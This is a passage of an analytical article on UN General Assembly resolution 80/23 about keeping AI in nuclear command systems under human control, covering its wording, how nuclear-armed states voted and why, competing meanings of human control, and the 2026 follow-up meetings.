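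In paragraph 2, the Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI will stay under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The second promise is weaker, because a program could rate an attack as 97% certain and recommend a strike without initiating the decision, as long as the president then made it. The Assembly also asks these states to explain how they put their policies into practice. That would be the most informative part, but the request is for voluntary explanations "without prejudice to national security".

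UN documents normally use "nuclear-weapon States" to mean the five countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as such: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could therefore argue that paragraph 2 is not addressed to them.

In paragraph 3, the Assembly only "stresses" an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures. It did not choose a forum or set a deadline. Mexico had assured the committee that the draft would cost nothing and create no new process. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text was too vague about follow-up.

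Paragraph 4, the only one with legal effect, put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. Under the UN Charter the Assembly controls its own agenda and budget, but on peace and security it can only make recommendations to states. "Demands" is more forceful than "urges" but has no more legal weight. The Security Council can give binding orders, but each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

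### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions and 22 members not voting. The table shows the votes, as reported by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, and the reasons each government gave. The reasons for China and Pakistan are Mennesson and Harjani's summaries.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text gave too little weight to the benefits of AI |
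| Russia | Against | The debate was premature, key terms had no agreed meaning, and nuclear-armed states should take the lead |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No explanation listed |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-armed states |
| India | Abstained | Concepts needed more discussion, AI could improve nuclear command, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out nuclear risks from AI outside command systems and ignored differences in how states run and disclose theirs |

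The list of explanations comes from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee closely. When the committee voted on 31 October, eight states opposed the draft. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists them as the same six nuclear-armed states plus Argentina and Burundi.

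The complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions opportunities only in using AI for disarmament, such as verifying that a country has given up its weapons. It does not mention that a classifier might spare officers a false alarm. Mexico wanted to avoid arguments for that kind of benefit. In a speech quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, it objected that talk of efficiency "reinforces the vision of more efficient militarization".

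Still, the missing sentence on benefits is a weak reason to vote against the resolution. Paragraph 1 lets a government put as much AI into its warning system as it likes, provided people stay in control. Australia, an American ally, made the same complaint about balance and voted in favour, as did Switzerland. Japan, another American ally, also raised the balance of risks and opportunities, but abstained.

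Better wording might not have won over the United States. It had supported a resolution on military AI in 2024, but voted against a similar one that the committee considered alongside the nuclear text, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Assembly later adopted that broader resolution by 167 votes to 5. Bjertén and Varella add that the American delegation called attempts to settle the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. France and Britain were not among the five countries that opposed the broader resolution in committee, so they do seem to object to the nuclear one in particular.

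Russia's delegate made a more developed case, arguing that nuclear command should not be separated from wider questions of strategic stability and that states had not even agreed on what "artificial intelligence" and "human control" mean. Any commitments would therefore be "speculative in nature", the delegate said, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It is true that states have not agreed on what human control means. But paragraph 3 calls on them to work out such common understandings, and Russia voted against that as well.

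The opponents also asked for separate votes on two paragraphs. The Assembly voted 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions, to keep a preamble paragraph about technical flaws in AI, including malfunctions, intrusion and "hallucinations" (false outputs presented as fact). Switzerland had abstained on that paragraph in committee because it thought the text mixed general digital risks with risks specific to AI and might exaggerate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. The Assembly also voted 104 to 8 to keep the paragraph that put the subject on its next agenda.

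No state requested a separate vote on the demand for human control. The opponents apparently objected less to that principle than to the description of the risks or to another debate a year later.

### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

France, Britain and the United States were among the governments that voted against the resolution, but they restated their own commitment to human control when explaining their votes. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, commits them to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They had used the same wording in 2022. Repeating it in October 2025 matters because it put the Trump administration on record behind wording that can cover missile warning and the transmission of orders. None of the American accounts of the talks with China uses wording that broad.

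American law is less clear, because the policy statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 does not mention missile warning. The statement to the UN is a better guide to whether an AI program for warning satellites needs human approval, but it is not binding.

China's commitment is the 2024 sentence it shares with the United States. India's commitment is similarly narrow. India's delegate told the committee that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans" (United Nations transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Russia has made no comparable public statement.

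The Assembly cited the American, Chinese, British and French commitments in the resolution's preamble and urged other states to make similar ones. All four governments declined to support the resolution.

### One targeting program, several tests

Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but little clarity about which actions this covers. One country may take "human control" to mean that a system cannot act until a person approves (a human in the loop), and another may take it to mean that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it (a human on the loop).

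The term "meaningful human control" comes from UN talks on autonomous weapons, which have centred on accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene. It usually implies that a person understands what the system is doing and has enough time and authority to refuse. Governments interpret the term very differently, and applying it to nuclear systems is contentious.

A hypothetical targeting program shows how much the results of these tests can differ. A president has ordered a nuclear strike on an enemy's mobile missile launchers. As the launchers move, the program chooses new targets for missiles still in their silos, making 40 changes in ten minutes. In one version, an officer has 15 seconds to approve each change by pressing a key. In the other, the changes take effect unless the officer presses a stop button.

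| Test | Officer approves each change | Officer can only stop changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Passes | Fails |
| Human on the loop | Passes | Passes |
| Meaningful human control | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| US–China sentence of 2024 | Passes | Passes |
| American, British and French commitment | Passes on a literal reading | Doubtful |
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | Probably passes | Doubtful |

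The first version has a human in the loop but probably not meaningful human control, because nobody can check satellite images of a missile launcher in 15 seconds. The officer would soon approve whatever appeared on the screen. Both versions satisfy the 2024 sentence, since a president decided to use nuclear weapons before the program chose anything.

The same software might pass the stricter test under other conditions. If the program made five changes in ten minutes, the officer would have two minutes for each and could look at the images. Eight officers sharing the 40 changes would also have two minutes for each. Whether control is meaningful therefore depends partly on workload and staffing, which an inspector could not learn from the program's code.

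Even the resolution's supporters described it differently. Australia said it signalled a need for human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to the narrow 2024 sentence. Zimbabwe wanted the weapons under "total and uncompromised human control". Iran praised the text for underscoring "meaningful human control", although the word "meaningful" does not appear in it. All three voted for the same paragraph, but an American system could satisfy Australia's version and still be one that Zimbabwe would consider a violation.

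Su and colleagues suggest that states clarify what human oversight requires for different nuclear functions, and that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. This is more promising than arguing over an adjective. For the targeting program, governments could discuss how many changes one officer may handle and what that officer must see first. They could do the same for missile warning, where the answers would differ. However, a government would have to reveal something about how its network operates, and the resolution lets it keep such details secret.

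### The UN meetings of 2026

The broader resolution on military AI led to an exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend. Participants mostly discussed conventional war, including the Maven system, which had helped American forces find targets in Iran earlier that year. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that people must make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

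Participants disagreed on what to do, with proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that governments prepare ideas for the General Assembly that autumn.

The talks on autonomous weapons, from which nuclear diplomats borrowed the idea of meaningful control, made little more progress. In November, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the resulting agreement, which left open whether any future rules would be binding. Nuclear negotiators who hope to adopt an agreed definition from those talks may have to wait a long time.

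A third group of states, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, was far more united. The treaty, in force since January 2021, bans the weapons outright. At the end of its first review conference, on 4 December 2026, the parties called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an AP report carried by the American radio station 95.5 WSB.

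Including signatories and observers, almost 150 countries took part in the conference. But the parties have already given up nuclear weapons, so they have no launch systems to keep under human control. Their appeal can work only by influencing governments that did not attend.

Melissa Parke, representing the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, thought the conference had already influenced some nuclear-armed states. Britain had opened an inquiry about the veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier, and France had just expanded compensation for victims of its tests. Parke said both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference. The timing suggests a link but does not show that the conference caused either step. Compensating people for past tests is also much easier for a government than accepting outside rules on how it commands its forces today.

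### Can a norm grow without the states that own the weapons?

Mennesson and Harjani consider the resolution a significant step even though it is not binding, because it gives diplomats a reference point and a forum for later talks in a field where governments disclose very little. They also think the opposition suggests the text has some value, since four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would have had less reason to vote against a worthless one.

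That last argument is weaker than it looks, because these governments often vote against nuclear resolutions. In the same statement, France, Britain and the United States rejected five others, partly over what those texts implied about the consequences of nuclear use. According to a United Nations summary, the committee adopted 63 resolutions and decisions that autumn, most of them after a recorded vote. Voting against one more text had little consequence for a government, so the vote is poor evidence that the government feared the text.

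The explanations of vote are better evidence, because they suggest that governments felt a need to justify themselves. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states gave one, and the American, British, French and Indian delegations used theirs to affirm human control. None defended letting a machine decide on nuclear war. This is some evidence of a norm, but only a minimal one, and most of these commitments are older than the resolution.

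*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more sceptical. It describes the resolution as a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories but has never entered into force, because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Bjertén and Varella still credit it with making nuclear testing taboo. Supporters of resolution 80/23 can fairly cite the treaty to argue that a text without full legal force may still change behaviour.

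But nuclear-armed states joined that restraint by stopping their own tests, and a worldwide network of sensors can detect an explosion, whereas no sensor can detect that an officer has stopped checking a program's advice. Even the testing norm is under strain. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered an immediate resumption of testing, and the United States cast the only vote against the annual resolution supporting the test-ban treaty.

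Resolution 80/23 has probably done little so far to change how any country commands its nuclear weapons. Its most practical contribution is the request in paragraph 2, because outsiders can see whether a government publishes a policy. A published policy would also give diplomats something specific to ask about. For example, if Britain announced that an officer must examine the original sensor data before confirming an attack, they could ask France whether it had the same rule.

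Mexico had already softened the draft to attract more support. The changes may have won over countries such as Switzerland, which praised them, but they did not win over any nuclear-armed state. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-armed states "still elected to turn their back".

The sponsors could try a different compromise in a later resolution. They could replace paragraph 1 with the promise the United States, Britain and France already make to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision, and add a sentence on how AI might reduce false alarms. France and Britain would find it hard to vote against that text. The United States might still object to the UN making rules for AI at all, and Russia would still want an agreed definition of human control first.
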